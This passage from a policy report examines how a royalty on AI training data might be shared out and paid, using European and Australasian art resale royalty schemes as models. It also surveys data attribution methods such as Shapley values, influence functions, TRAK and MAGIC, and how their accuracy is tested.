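Suppose the pool is as concentrated as French resale royalties. In France, 70% of artists received less than €1,000, which is 31% of the average. The top 5% received at least 4.7 times the average, and about 9.4 times if, as estimated, they took 47% of the money. Applying these ratios to works instead of artists gives the following yearly payments, before collection costs.

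| | 100 million works | 1 billion works |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $10 | $1 |
| French concentration, lowest 70% of works | under $3.10 | under $0.31 |
| French concentration, top 5%, minimum | $47 | $4.70 |
| French concentration, top 5%, average | $94 | $9.40 |

Even the top works would earn little. French auction royalties averaged €310 per work sold, and paying $310 a year for each of 100 million works would cost $31 billion, or 31% of the two companies' revenue.

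A resale royalty differs from a training data royalty mainly in that it pays nothing on works that nobody resells. ADAGP's €5.9 million covered only about 19,000 sales. If the French figures included every painter who received nothing, the royalties would look far more concentrated. A training data royalty with equal shares would pay for every work in the collection. That is more equal, but each payment would be too small to matter to someone with a handful of works, and may be too small to be worth sending.

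### Works held, popularity and ownership

Equal payments per work could still be very unequal per contributor, because some contributors own far more works than others. If a million individuals held ten works each and 90 companies held a million each, a payment of $10 a work would give each individual $100 and each company $10 million. The companies would receive 90% of the money, although they would be fewer than one in 10,000 of the contributors. Payments would be much more concentrated than France's resale royalties are.

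If each contributor were capped at $1 million, the companies would receive $90 million in total, leaving $910 million for the individuals, or $910 each. But a publisher could get around the cap by dividing its archive among subsidiaries, so the law would have to treat companies under common ownership as one contributor.

The result also depends on what counts as a work. If a 90,000-word novel and a 900-word news article each count as one work, they earn the same $10. Paying by the word would give the novelist 100 times as much as the article's owner, but it would also reward wordiness and could not be applied to photographs.

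Administrators could instead pay according to popularity, for example by counting how often a chatbot cites each source. This would bring the payments closer to those of the art market, where a few artists' work attracts most of the money. Popularity is arguably a better measure of value than a count of files, since a system that retrieves one article a million times has made more use of it than of an article it never retrieves. But a large publisher with popular articles would gain from both the size of its archive and the attention it receives. Equal shares per work would at least pay an obscure blogger as much per post as a newspaper receives per article.

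Ownership could matter more than either, because the person who made a work often doesn't own its copyright. The resale right largely avoids this problem because it stays with artists and their heirs even if they have sold the copyright. The Australian review describes the family of a renowned Aboriginal painter whose copyright someone else had owned for many years. The family had received nothing when his pictures were reproduced but did receive royalties when his paintings were resold.

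Licensing money usually goes to whoever owns the copyright instead. In Australia, schools pay an annual fee to copy published material, and Copyright Agency (2026) shows how it will divide the A$45.1 million left from the 2026 fees after deductions. A pool for publications gets 89%, or about A$40 million, which goes to publishers and to writers and illustrators who have a share in a book. A separate pool for artists gets 6%, and one mainly for writers in periodicals and collected works gets 3%, or about A$1.4 million. A writer's income from the scheme depends heavily on the publishing contract.

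A training data royalty could follow either model. If a reporter has written 3,000 articles for a newspaper that owns the copyright, a royalty of $10 an article comes to $30,000 a year. If the royalty belongs to the copyright owner, the newspaper receives all of it and the reporter gets only what the employment contract provides, which may be nothing. If the law reserves half for authors and doesn't let them sign it away, the reporter receives $15,000. If the same fund were split among a billion works instead of 100 million, the reporter's half would be $1,500.

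## What it costs to collect and pay out

Before an artist receives a resale royalty, someone has to find the sale, check that a royalty is due, collect the money and work out whom to pay. The art trade and artists share the cost of this work.

### One royalty from sale to bank account

Suppose a London auction house sells a painting by a living British artist for £20,000, which earns the artist a royalty of £800. The collecting society DACS probably knew the sale was coming. *WIPO Toolkit on Artist's Resale Right (Part II)* (Ricketson, 2025) describes how DACS's researchers go through auction houses' websites, forecast which works will qualify, and later compare the forecast with what the trade reports.

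Every quarter, DACS writes to the businesses that seem to have made qualifying sales. They have 90 days to reply with each work's title, medium, sale price and sale date, the artist's name and, if known, the artist's nationality and years of birth and death. If a business doesn't reply, DACS can ask a court to order it to.

Not every country's artists qualify for resale royalties, and working out which artists do is the art trade's largest single administrative cost, according to the European Commission. In 2025, £2.9 million, nearly a third of the money DACS owed to artists, went to foreign collecting societies.

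DACS confirms the details and invoices the auction house for £800. The house has usually already added this to the buyer's bill, but *The Artist's Resale Right*, a guide for the trade by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, warns that sellers and their agents stay liable regardless of the contract. The auction house therefore still owes the money if the buyer doesn't pay.

DACS then has to find the artist, which is easy if they have registered a bank account but harder for an estate with several heirs or a disputed will. DACS keeps 15%, or £120, and sends the artist the remaining £680 in one of its monthly payments.

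| Step | Who does the work | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting the sale | Auction house | Auction house |
| Checking price, authorship and nationality | Auction house and DACS | Auction house, and the artist through the fee |
| Invoicing and chasing late payers | DACS | The artist, through the fee |
| Finding the artist or heirs | DACS | The artist, through the fee |
| Sending the money | DACS | The artist, through the fee |

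A sale abroad can involve two fees. If the painting sold in Paris with a royalty of €800, the French society ADAGP would keep 13% and DACS would keep 5% of the rest. The artist would receive €661.

### What the trade spends

British auction houses told the Intellectual Property Office that setting up their systems had cost about £1 million. Half the businesses in a survey for the same office put the running cost at about £10 per transaction, while large auction houses put it at £13 to £27. The yearly cost at £10 each was about £50,000, which implies some 5,000 transactions. The European Commission later heard estimates of up to €50 per transaction.

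These figures are modest, though they come from businesses that opposed the royalty and most date from 2007, when only living artists qualified. British and foreign artists were then earning about £2.5 million a year in royalties, so £50,000 was 2% of the money collected. Spreading the set-up cost over ten years would add £100,000 a year, for a total of 6%. Artists paid more than that through the society's fee.

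Small dealers, by contrast, have few sales over which to spread the work. Official reviews found that dealers in Britain typically spent 95 minutes a quarter on the royalty and those in Australia an average of three hours. The New Zealand Ministry for Culture and Heritage's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2023), prepared for that country's own scheme, valued the British dealers' time at £26.40 in 2021 wages. That is about £106 a year, which is a nuisance for a gallery that makes one qualifying sale but trivial for one that makes fifty.

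The cost per transaction hardly depends on the price, so it is largest relative to the royalty on cheap works. On a work sold for £1,000, the royalty is £40. If the trade spends £10 and DACS keeps £6, it costs £16 to get £34 to the artist. On a work that earns the maximum royalty of £12,500, the trade still spends about £10, while DACS keeps £1,875. Artists with expensive work therefore subsidise the collection of small royalties.

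New Zealand's officials considered collection costs when they chose a minimum sale price for the royalty. They preferred NZ$1,000, but the Ministry for Culture and Heritage reported that some people objected during the consultation that handling a sale at that price would cost more than the fee it brought in. The royalty on a NZ$1,000 sale would be NZ$50, and the collecting agency's 20% share would be NZ$10. The government set the minimum at NZ$2,000, which doubles both amounts. The higher minimum would have excluded 495 of 1,679 sales in the 2020 auction figures.

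### What the societies keep

Most of the deduction rates below come from answers that collecting societies gave Ricketson.

| Country | Deduction | Artist receives from a royalty of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 10% | 900 |
| France (ADAGP, 2024) | 13% | 870 |
| Britain (DACS, 2025) | 15% | 850 |
| Australia | 15%, plus 10% tax on the fee | 835 |
| New Zealand | 20% | 800 |
| Germany | 15%, plus 7% for cultural and social purposes | 780 |
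| Hungary | 25% | 750 |
| Norway | About 33% | About 670 |

ADAGP's board sets its rate each year, and the rate generally can't exceed 15%. Copyright Agency's *Administration fees* confirms the Australian rate until September 2026. That rate was 10% until July 2015, when the society raised it because of rising costs, according to the arts news site ArtsHub. Rates across Europe once varied even more. Parliament of Australia's *Resale royalty* (2004) put administration there at 10% to 40% of the royalty.

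A small market doesn't always mean a high fee. Estonia has fewer than ten galleries and auction houses to monitor, and its collecting society can simply contact them when in doubt. Norway's society also describes its market as small and transparent, but its fee is three times as high as Estonia's.

The deduction can also be lower than the real cost. In 2025, DACS spent £1.64 million on the resale right but kept £1.51 million in fees. It covered the difference mainly with interest on royalties it had collected but not yet paid out. Artists didn't receive that interest, so they bore a little more than the official rate.

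Taxpayers have helped fund the schemes in Australia and New Zealand. ArtsHub reports that the Australian government put A$2.2 million into its scheme, and that a review estimated running costs of up to A$350,000 a year. With a 15% fee, the society would need A$2.3 million of royalties a year to cover those costs. The scheme's royalties totalled A$16 million by March 2025, or about A$1.1 million a year. Copyright Agency had expected the scheme to pay for itself by 2020, and the consultants who modelled it had expected it to do so by 2025.

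New Zealand promised NZ$954,000 over three and a half years to the agency managing its resale royalties, according to Scoop's *Apply Now To Manage Visual Artist Resale Royalties*. Officials had calculated that even a 25% fee, raising about NZ$219,000 a year from auction sales, would not have covered the agency's costs at the sales levels of 2018 to 2020. Spread over the 1,679 sales of 2020, those costs would have been at least NZ$130 per sale, more than the whole royalty on a work sold for NZ$2,000.

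Most of the agency's spending goes on staff and software that it needs whether it handles 1,200 sales or 1,700. The only cost that matters in deciding whether to include one more cheap sale is the extra cost of handling it, so some cheap sales may still be worth including despite the average cost.

The scheme started better than the officials had feared. It recorded more than NZ$1 million in royalties in its first year, according to *A year in, resale royalties have hit $1 million* (Libeau, 2025), an article produced in partnership with the agency's parent organisation. The 20% fee on that amount is about NZ$200,000.

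### The missing £32 million

Shaw reports that by February 2026, DACS had collected more than £176 million since the British royalty began and had paid out more than £144 million. A 15% fee on everything collected would be £26.4 million, which leaves £5.6 million of the difference unexplained.

The fee was probably slightly lower on average, because DACS keeps only 5% of royalties it receives from foreign societies. In 2025, its fees were 14.1% of its resale income. If that was typical, fees account for £24.9 million of the gap, leaving £7.1 million. So about four-fifths of the gap is fees, and £6 million or £7 million is money DACS hasn't yet paid out, equal to seven to nine months of payments at the 2025 rate.

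Some of that is waiting for the next payment. The rest belongs to artists or heirs whom DACS hasn't found, or who haven't settled who inherits. DACS holds such money for six years and apparently pays most of it to its owners in that time. Only £34,000 passed the six-year limit at the end of 2025, equal to 0.3% of that year's resale income.

### Sales that nobody reports

DACS's accounts omit royalties on sales it never hears about, such as private gallery sales. In Britain, dealers make perhaps half of all art sales but have supplied less than 20% of the royalties.

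If dealers and auction houses sell the same amount, dealers' 20% share of royalties means that £1 of their sales yields a quarter as much in royalties as £1 of auction sales. Part of the difference is legitimate, because galleries sell much new work on behalf of the artist, and no royalty is due on a first sale. Some of their resales also fall under the exemption for recently bought stock. Nobody outside the galleries knows how much of the difference these sales explain.

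ADAGP told Ricketson that information about gallery sales is "very opaque". Its staff often can't tell whether a gallery was selling a painting for the artist or had bought it first, and a royalty is due only if the gallery had bought it. The German society, Bild-Kunst, collects on gallery sales only when the artist asks it to.

Collecting societies have tried both pressure and persuasion to get dealers to report sales. Bild-Kunst can demand an inspection of a dealer's books, but has used this power only twice in ten years. It also has agreements with the trade associations, whose members can get a 10% credit on the royalty if they agree to report their sales. French societies can ask the tax authorities for a dealer's turnover. Italy's society carries out checks with the fiscal police. Sweden's society has no right to examine a gallery's records. Romania's says that dealers' reluctance to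 report has led to "countless court cases".

In Britain, the collecting society ACS warned in 2014 that the trade's "honeymoon" on accurate reporting was ending, The Art Newspaper reported. The dealer Ivor Braka, a long-standing opponent of the royalty, ended up in court for not paying and now complies. DACS told Ricketson that its quarterly requests work reasonably well, though it would like the power to audit.

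### California, where artists had to collect for themselves

California's resale royalty began in 1977 without a collecting society. The seller had to find the artist and pay the 5% royalty within 90 days, or send the money to the California Arts Council, a state agency, which would look for the artist. Sellers didn't have to report their sales to anyone. Artists who received nothing could sue, but first they had to discover the sale. On a work sold for $2,000, the royalty was $100, and few artists would sue a dealer for that, even if they might recover their legal costs.

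In the 34 years to 2011, about 400 artists received a total of roughly $328,000 under California's resale royalty law. That averages less than $10,000 a year, though the total may miss payments that sellers made directly to artists. DACS, a UK collecting society, now collects more than the 34-year total in two weeks.

In 2011, the painter Chuck Close and others sued Sotheby's, Christie's and eBay for unpaid royalties. The case led to three main rulings:

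- In 2012, a federal trial court struck down the whole law. It applied to Californian sellers even when the sale took place in another state, and the US Constitution doesn't let a state regulate business conducted entirely elsewhere.
- In 2015, the federal appeals court for the region agreed about sales outside California but removed only that part of the law. Sales within the state still owed the royalty.
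- In 2018, the appeals court held that the federal Copyright Act of 1976 overrides state laws that create equivalent rights. Federal law lets the owner of a painting resell it without owing the artist anything, and California had attached a charge to that freedom.

The federal act took effect on 1 January 1978, so the Californian royalty survived only for sales made during 1977, and hardly anyone could still bring a claim over those. An American state that tried to make AI developers pay for copying works would probably face the same preemption objection, since control over copying is central to federal copyright.

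Artists were receiving little money under California's law long before the courts ended it. California's art market is smaller than Britain's, but not by nearly enough to explain the difference in the amounts collected. The main lesson is that a right to a royalty brings artists little money unless someone looks for the sales.

### Why artists collect through societies

DACS deals with more than 1,200 galleries, auction houses and dealers. An artist working alone would have to watch all of them for perhaps one sale in several years, but one researcher can check a catalogue for thousands of artists. Paying the society also spares dealers from having to judge who an artist's real heirs are. ADAGP says that "fake" heirs have contacted dealers to claim royalties.

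In Britain, Denmark, Sweden, Italy and Hungary, among others, artists can collect resale royalties only through a society. British artists can choose between DACS and ACS, and DACS collects for those who don't choose. Membership is optional in France, Germany and the Netherlands, although in Germany only a society can demand information from dealers.

In Australia, Copyright Agency publishes each resale it learns of, and the artist then has 21 days to tell it not to collect. In New Zealand, artists can refuse the money, but the seller has to pay it anyway. Officials wanted to stop dealers from pressing artists to opt out as a condition of buying their work.

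Compulsory collection produces unclaimed money because the society collects for people who have never heard of it. The European Commission found that societies sometimes failed to distribute up to 5% of royalties where collection was compulsory, while those that collected only for members could usually pay out everything. That higher payout rate leaves out artists who haven't joined. The society doesn't collect for them, and the art trade keeps their royalties unless they make a claim.

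### What happens to unclaimed royalties

EU law makes societies keep unclaimed royalties for at least three years, after which their members decide what to do with them, within limits that each country may set. The answers vary:

| Country | Wait | Where the money goes |
|---|---|---|
| Britain (DACS) | 6 years | Members vote, most recently to return it to the trade |
| Australia | 6 years | Any other owners of the same royalty, then whoever paid it, then collection costs |
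| New Zealand | 6 years | A fund to support artists' careers |
| Germany | 3 years | The society's members |
| Hungary | 3 years | 90% to a national cultural fund |
| France (estates without heirs) | 5 years | Artists' pensions |

The rule for unclaimed royalties affects how hard people will look for the owner. A collecting society whose members share the unclaimed money has a reason to search less carefully for non-members. If the money goes back to the trade, dealers gain when records are poor. A separate cultural fund avoids both problems, but it needs its own staff and rules.

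Unclaimed resale royalties are too small to matter much. In 2025, DACS's members voted on what to do with £26,800 in unclaimed royalties, and £25,200 went back to the businesses that had paid it. Unclaimed money would be a much larger problem for a training data royalty.

### When a payment is worth making

A training data royalty would be easier to collect than a resale royalty, because few companies would pay it, but harder to pay out, because millions of people would be owed a share. If ten AI companies owed £1 billion a year between them and auditing each one's revenue cost £1 million, the audits would take 1% of the money. That would be far cheaper, in proportion, than collecting resale royalties from 1,200 art businesses.

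The expense would come in paying the money out. A payment is worth making only if

payment > cost of identifying the person + cost of sending the money

We use £10 as an illustrative cost per payment, borrowed from the British art trade's estimate for handling one sale. A bank transfer costs much less, but someone also has to check claimants' identities and confirm that they own the rights to the works. The £10 excludes the computing needed to estimate each person's share.

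One way to save money is to pay less often. The table compares five annual payments with a single payment after five years.

| Royalty per year | Earned in five years | Received if paid annually | Received if paid once |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | £5 | £0 | £0 |
| £3 | £15 | £0 | £5 |
| £20 | £100 | £50 | £90 |
| £100 | £500 | £450 | £490 |

Letting royalties build up before paying them out leaves something for the contributor who earns £3 a year, but costs still take two-thirds of the money. Each payment would have to be at least £67 to keep costs down to DACS's 15%, and that contributor would wait 22 years for it. Many people move or die in that time, which makes it more expensive to find whoever is owed the money.

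If the £1 billion belonged to 50 million contributors, they would be owed an average of £20 each. Paying everyone once a year would cost £500 million (£10 each), half the pool. If the money were as concentrated as French resale royalties, where 70% of artists receive less than 31% of the average, 35 million people would be owed less than £6.20 each, so paying them would cost more than they were owed. Paying only the other 15 million would cost £150 million, or 15% of the pool, which would match DACS's rate but leave most contributors with nothing.

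If better technology cut the whole cost of a payment to £1, paying all 50 million contributors would take 5% of the pool. Adding the royalty to an existing payment would be cheaper still. A writers' society that pays its members every year could include the AI royalty in the same transfer at almost no extra cost, so even a £1 royalty would be worth passing on.

This kind of pooling has its own costs. The Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) sells British schools and businesses licences to photocopy and scan published works. CLA's *Annual Transparency Report* (2025) shows revenue of £108.9 million and distributions of £95.4 million, a difference of 12.4%, though some of that could be due to timing. Part of the money goes to DACS, which keeps 14% before paying artists. If both percentages are taken from £100 in turn, the artist gets about £75.

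Larger pools don't seem to reduce the percentage deducted much. Copyright Agency (2025) allocated more than A$113 million to creators in one year, dozens of times what the resale scheme handles. It deducts 14.9% from most licence fees, almost the same as the 15% it takes from resale royalties.

### Contributors outside any society

A collecting society can pass on small sums cheaply only to people whose details it already has. Novelists, composers and press photographers often belong to one, but most people who have written product reviews, forum posts or small pieces of software don't, and many of them used invented names.

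One solution is to let contributors come forward. DACS does this with its share of photocopying money, which artists claim through a website during a few months each year. The artists do much of the identification work themselves. Registering with New Zealand's resale scheme took Libeau four minutes. At £15 an hour, that time is worth £1, so a person who expects £1 a year might just register. Proving authorship of a hundred anonymous forum posts would take much longer. It is also difficult for the society to contact artists first, since some in New Zealand took its emails about their royalties for a scam.

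Legislators could instead follow Sweden and let a society that represents a substantial number of authors collect for all of them. Sweden's society represents about 9,000 visual artists of its own and another 150,000 from abroad. This approach would settle what developers owe, but it wouldn't find the missing authors. A society of professional writers would collect for a much larger group of people who had never joined and had no vote in it.

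Suppose the society can't find the owners of 60% of the £1 billion, compared with at most 5% in the European resale schemes. If it divides the unclaimed money among its members, as in the German example, they receive £1 billion instead of the £400 million they are due, and publishers and professional authors collect money owed to people who wrote forum posts. If the unclaimed money goes back to the developers, as it has to the British art trade, a 1% royalty becomes a 0.4% royalty, and developers pay less when they keep poorer records of whose work they used.

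With a public fund, neither group would have this reason to neglect the search. The fund could pay for libraries, open archives or grants to new writers, which might do more good than 50 million payments of a few pounds. But the money would no longer go to the people whose work the developers had used, and the developers' payment would be closer to a tax than a royalty.

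## Methods for tracing model output to training data

A collecting society that could pay every contributor would still have to decide how much each one gets. Unless it pays equally or by word count, it needs data attribution to estimate how much each work contributed.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Suppose a music service sells a generated folk song, and a singer wonders whether the service owes her money. She could be asking any of four things:

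1. Did the developer train on her recordings?
2. Does the new song resemble one of them?
3. Would the song have come out differently without them?
4. How much did they improve the model as a whole?

Similarity alone doesn't show whether a recording influenced a model's output. A generated song can sound like an older one because both follow the conventions of folk music, even if the model never trained on the older song. A singer's recordings could also have taught the model something about rhythm that affects thousands of songs unlike hers.

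*A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) separates the first two questions for the music model MusicGen. MusicGen's developers name the sources of the about 20,000 hours of licensed music they trained it on. To test whether the model copies that music, they prompted it with excerpts from the training recordings and counted how often the continuation matched the original.

Paying a royalty in equal shares only requires knowing whose work was in the training data. Resemblance between an output and a training work matters most in copyright lawsuits. If the service owed a royalty on each song it sold, a singer's share would depend on how that song would have differed without her work. But subscriptions and API fees aren't tied to individual outputs, so dividing that money requires an estimate of what each work added to the model as a whole. The fairest way to measure this is probably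 with a sample of customers' requests, since a poem adds little to a service that people mostly use for tax returns.

### Leaving one contributor out

The direct way to find out what a contributor added is to train the model again without that contributor's work. Let v(S) be a score for the model that results from training on the collection S, such as the probability it gives to a particular song or its accuracy on a sample of requests. Then

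leave-one-out effect of i = v(everyone) − v(everyone except i)

Measuring each contributor's effect by retraining the model without their work requires the complete training collection, the developer's training program, and one extra training run per contributor. For 1,000 contributors, the developer would train 1,001 models, including the original.

The method fails when works can substitute for each other. Farchy and Blain give the example of two owners with nearly identical data. Removing one owner's data barely affects the model because the other's remains, so both owners score close to zero, even if the model would be much worse without both sets of data. This would happen often with web text, where hundreds of sites may carry the same news agency report.

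A second problem is that two training runs on the same collection produce somewhat different models, because training usually starts from random weights and takes the data in random order. If removing one song changes the model by less than this random variation, comparing a model trained with the song to one trained without it won't reveal the song's effect.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, deals with the problem of duplicates. It averages what a contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could have joined. Farchy and Blain illustrate it with three invented owners, of whom A has landscapes, B has portraits and C has abstract art. A model scores 50 when trained on A's pictures alone, 40 on B's and 30 on C's. It scores 80 when trained on A's and B's together, 80 on A's and C's, and 60 on B's and C's. Trained on all three collections, it scores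 100.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| A, C, B | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| B, A, C | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| B, C, A | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| C, A, B | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| C, B, A | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| **Average** | **45** | **30** | **25** |

If the picture earns $100, A therefore receives $45, B $30 and C $25. (Farchy and Blain print 42.5, 32.5 and 25 because they mistakenly count A as adding 30 to B's pictures instead of 40, and B as adding 30 to the other two collections instead of 20. The errors cancel, so their total is still 100.) Leaving out one owner at a time would credit A with 40 and the others with 20 each, which leaves 20 of the 100 points unassigned.

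For n contributors, the general formula is

Shapley value of i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every group S of contributors that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number in that group. The fraction with factorials is the share of all possible joining orders in which the members of S, and no one else, join before i.

Suppose two owners hold identical archives, and either archive alone raises the score from 0 to 60. Whoever joins first adds 60 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 30 across the two possible orders. That split seems fair, but an owner who registered the same archive under two names would get 40 of the 60.

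The main obstacle is the amount of computation. An exact calculation needs a separate model for every possible group of data owners, and n owners form 2ⁿ groups, including the empty one. Three owners make 8 groups and 20 make more than a million. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a free software library for data attribution, calls this infeasible for even tiny datasets. Researchers can instead randomly sample some of the orders in which owners could be added, or test owners in batches. Farchy and Blain cite a comparison in which no shortcut was both precise and fast enough.

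### Influence functions and TRAK

An influence function estimates the effect of leaving out a document without retraining. Imagine that each document has a dial that sets how strongly it counts in training, where 1 is normal and 0 means removal. The method calculates how the output would change if someone turned the dial down very slightly, then assumes that the change continues at the same rate all the way to 0. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, give the standard formula for a document d and an output q:

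influence of d on q = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

L is the model's error, −log p, which training is meant to reduce. The gradient ∇L(d) lists how fast the error on d changes as each weight in the model changes. If the gradients for d and q point in similar directions, training on d also made the model better at producing q. The Hessian, H, is a table of how the gradient changes as the weights change, and multiplying by its inverse corrects for those changes.

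Influence functions need the model's final weights, a gradient for each training document, and the Hessian (H), which is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The number of entries in H is the square of the number of weights, or 10¹⁸ for a model with a billion weights, so nobody computes it in full. Two common methods, EK-FAC and LoGra, use simplified versions of it.

Influence functions approximate leave-one-out, not the Shapley value as Farchy and Blain claim, so near-identical works still get too little credit. The formula also assumes that training has settled at the bottom of a smooth, bowl-shaped error curve, which isn't true of large neural networks.

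TRAK, a related method, uses random projection to squeeze each gradient into a much shorter list, written φ. Its score is roughly

φ(q)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹ φ(d) × (1 − p)

Φ is the stack of short lists for all the training documents, λ controls how strongly the method corrects for patterns those documents share, and p is the probability the model gives to the content of d. Averaging over several separately trained models makes the scores more reliable, but it requires training each of those models.

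Yu and colleagues tested how repetition affects these methods. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-weight language model, on invented facts, which it could have learned only from documents they had written. They asked about each fact and measured what share of its true sources the methods ranked at the top. When one document stated each fact, TRAK found about 90% of the sources and EK-FAC 70%. When 50 differently worded documents stated each fact, TRAK found fewer than 10% and EK-FAC 45%. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the questions reduced TRAK's result to almost zero. A simple keyword search did well throughout, because the invented names appeared in both the questions and the sources.

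The factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives a word, causes part of the problem. It also appears in ordinary gradients. If the model predicts a word with 99% confidence, the factor shrinks that word's gradient a hundredfold, so the source of a phrase receives less credit the better the model has learned it. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document. The share of sources found rose 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods, but the test used only about 50 artificial facts.

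In real web data, the documents that taught a model a fact may not mention it. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites research in which the most influential passages were not always those that stated the fact, although the two matched more closely in larger models.

### Following a single training run

In-Run Data Shapley works while the model is training. At every step, it checks how much each document in the current batch helps the model on a separate set of test questions. In its simplest form,

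credit for document i = Σ ηₜ ∇L(test) · ∇L(i)

The sum covers the steps t that used document i, and ηₜ is the size of step t. Farchy and Blain report that computing the sum adds little to training time. The method directly estimates what each work added to the model as a whole, which is the estimate needed to divide a royalty pool funded by subscription revenue.

But the developer has to choose the test questions before training starts and can't work out credit for an individual output later. The calculation also covers only the order in which training used the documents. Farchy and Blain judged in 2025 that the method still lacked large-scale testing.

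*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates exactly how a model's output depends on the weight given to each document in training. The method saves the model's state during training, then works back from the final output through the whole run, one step at a time. It doesn't need the Hessian approximations that make other influence estimates inaccurate.

Tracing one output with this method takes about three to five times as much computation as training the model. The developer must also have saved the intermediate states from training, so an outsider who downloads only the final weights can't run the method on the original training. Some training programs must be changed before the method works, because a tiny change in how much a training example counts would otherwise have erratic effects. The method predicts the effect of removing data by extending a straight line from the effect of such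 a small change, so its predictions get worse as more data is removed.

### Similarity search, unlearning and watermarks

Similarity search is much cheaper. A separate program turns each training work and each output into a list of numbers called an embedding, then compares the lists:

similarity of x and y = x · y ÷ (|x| |y|)

A cosine similarity of 1 means that the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Anyone with the training collection can make this comparison without access to the model's weights. It is a good way to find copies, but it can't establish that the model learned anything from them.

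Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *STRIDE* by planting copies of maths problems in a small language model's training data. A similarity method found the copies of 89.8% of the problems the model had memorised and 94.2% of those it had not. Farchy and Blain describe a similar failure with pictures. When researchers fine-tuned an image model on a known picture, similarity tools often found it but also credited look-alikes that had played no direct part.

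Unlearning works in the opposite direction from leave-one-out. The researcher adjusts the model to forget a particular output, then checks which training works it has become worse at reproducing:

credit for work i = error on i after forgetting − error on i before

This method requires the model's weights and the training collection, plus a short adjustment and a pass through the collection for each output. In the image study that Farchy and Blain describe, regenerating a picture without the highest-scoring works gave a very different result. They found no evidence that the method would work on very large collections. *TrueMuse* (2026) reports that researchers have since applied it to music, and introduces what it calls the first benchmark for text-to-music attribution with known sources.

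Watermarks must be added before training, so they can't help with models that developers have already trained. In ProMark, which researchers at Adobe helped develop, the developer sorts pictures into groups, such as one photographer's work or pictures of laptops, and hides a different invisible pattern in each group. The model learns to reproduce these patterns along with the pictures, so a detector can look for them in its output. A detected pattern is better evidence of influence than a resemblance, but it identifies a group rather than a single work and doesn't measure how much the group contributed. Farchy and Blain consider ProMark a proof of concept.

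A service can avoid some of this guesswork by logging which recordings it uses to generate each song. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) describes music systems that do this, for instance with recordings the user picked as references. The log is reliable for those recordings, but it omits the music the model was trained on.

### Testing whether the scores are right

The usual accuracy test compares an attribution method's predictions with what happens when researchers retrain the model on less data. The result is called the linear datamodeling score:

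1. Choose many random subsets of the training data.
2. For each subset, add up the method's scores for the documents in it. The total is the prediction.
3. Train a new model on each subset and measure its actual error on a chosen output.
4. Rank the subsets by prediction and by actual result, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

A score of 1 means the rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means the method does no better than guessing. Squaring the score gives roughly the share of the variation that the method explains.

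This test requires a lot of computation. *LoRIF* (2026), which presents a kind of influence function that needs less computation, used 100 subsets and trained five small GPT-2 language models from scratch on each, for a total of 500 models. The retraining checks in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or roughly eight months on a single chip. Retraining a frontier model hundreds of times is impractical. For large models, *LoRIF* instead recommends training the finished model a little more on the highest-scoring documents and checking whether it becomes more likely to produce the output.

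Low scores don't always mean that the attribution method is bad, because randomness in retraining also lowers them. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, use the formula

measured score = true score ÷ √(1 + λ ÷ R)

where R is the number of models trained on each subset and λ is the size of the random variation relative to the real differences between subsets. (This λ has nothing to do with the one in TRAK.) For a small image classifier, they estimated λ at 3.43. A perfect method would then score only 0.48 with one model per subset and 0.77 with five. For GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, λ was 0.39, so a perfect method would score 0.96 with five models. Noise of that size can't explain why most methods score below 0.4 on language models. Vary and colleagues show how to correct for it using as few as two models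 per subset.

Adding up individual scores is also a simplification. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of data, in which the model works only if it is trained on at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. By symmetry, each group's Shapley value is a quarter. Removing groups 1 and 3 does no harm, while removing groups 1 and 2 makes the model useless, but adding up the values predicts that removing any two groups will halve performance.

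### Results for language models

Farchy and Blain's main evidence on accuracy was a 2024 study by Deng and colleagues, in which TRAK reached a correlation of about 0.3 on a fairly small music collection. Researchers have since done far better, but only in small experiments or in the last stage of training.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) tests MAGIC alongside its own version of the method, which uses fewer computing resources. The table includes the paper's result for full MAGIC on a language model.

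| Study | Model | Training data attributed | Best score | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom | ResNet-9, an image classifier | 50,000 images | 0.96 (MAGIC) | about 0.25 |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Gemma-2B, a language model | Fine-tuning only | 0.97 (MAGIC) | about 0 |
| Quirke and colleagues | GPT-2, about 125 million weights | Fine-tuning only | 0.98 (MAGIC) | 0.18 to 0.39 |
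| Chen and colleagues | Language model, 92 million weights | Fine-tuning only, 2,048 passages | 0.995 (MAGIC) | – |
| Dagli and colleagues | Language models, 286 million to 1.38 billion weights | All pretraining, 2.7 to 18.2 billion tokens | 0.16 to 0.18 (STRIDE) | 0.07 to 0.16 |

MAGIC's scores are impressive, and Quirke and colleagues confirmed them with their own implementation. Part of its lead comes from the test setup. Ilyas and Engstrom hold all the randomness fixed and predict how one particular model would have changed, whereas older methods predict how models would change on average. Their best scores also come from tests that remove a random 1% of the data.

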